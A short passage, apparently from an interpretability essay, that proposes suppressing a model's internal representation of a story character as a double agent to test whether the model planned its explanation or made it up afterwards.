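The method used on rhymes could provide a test that depends less on readers' taste. Researchers could look for a representation of Bob as a double agent while the model is writing the attack, then suppress it and let the model continue. If Bob then attacked in earnest, the model had probably planned the explanation. If the attack stayed the same and only the explanation changed, the model had more likely invented it afterwards, as the conjecture predicts.
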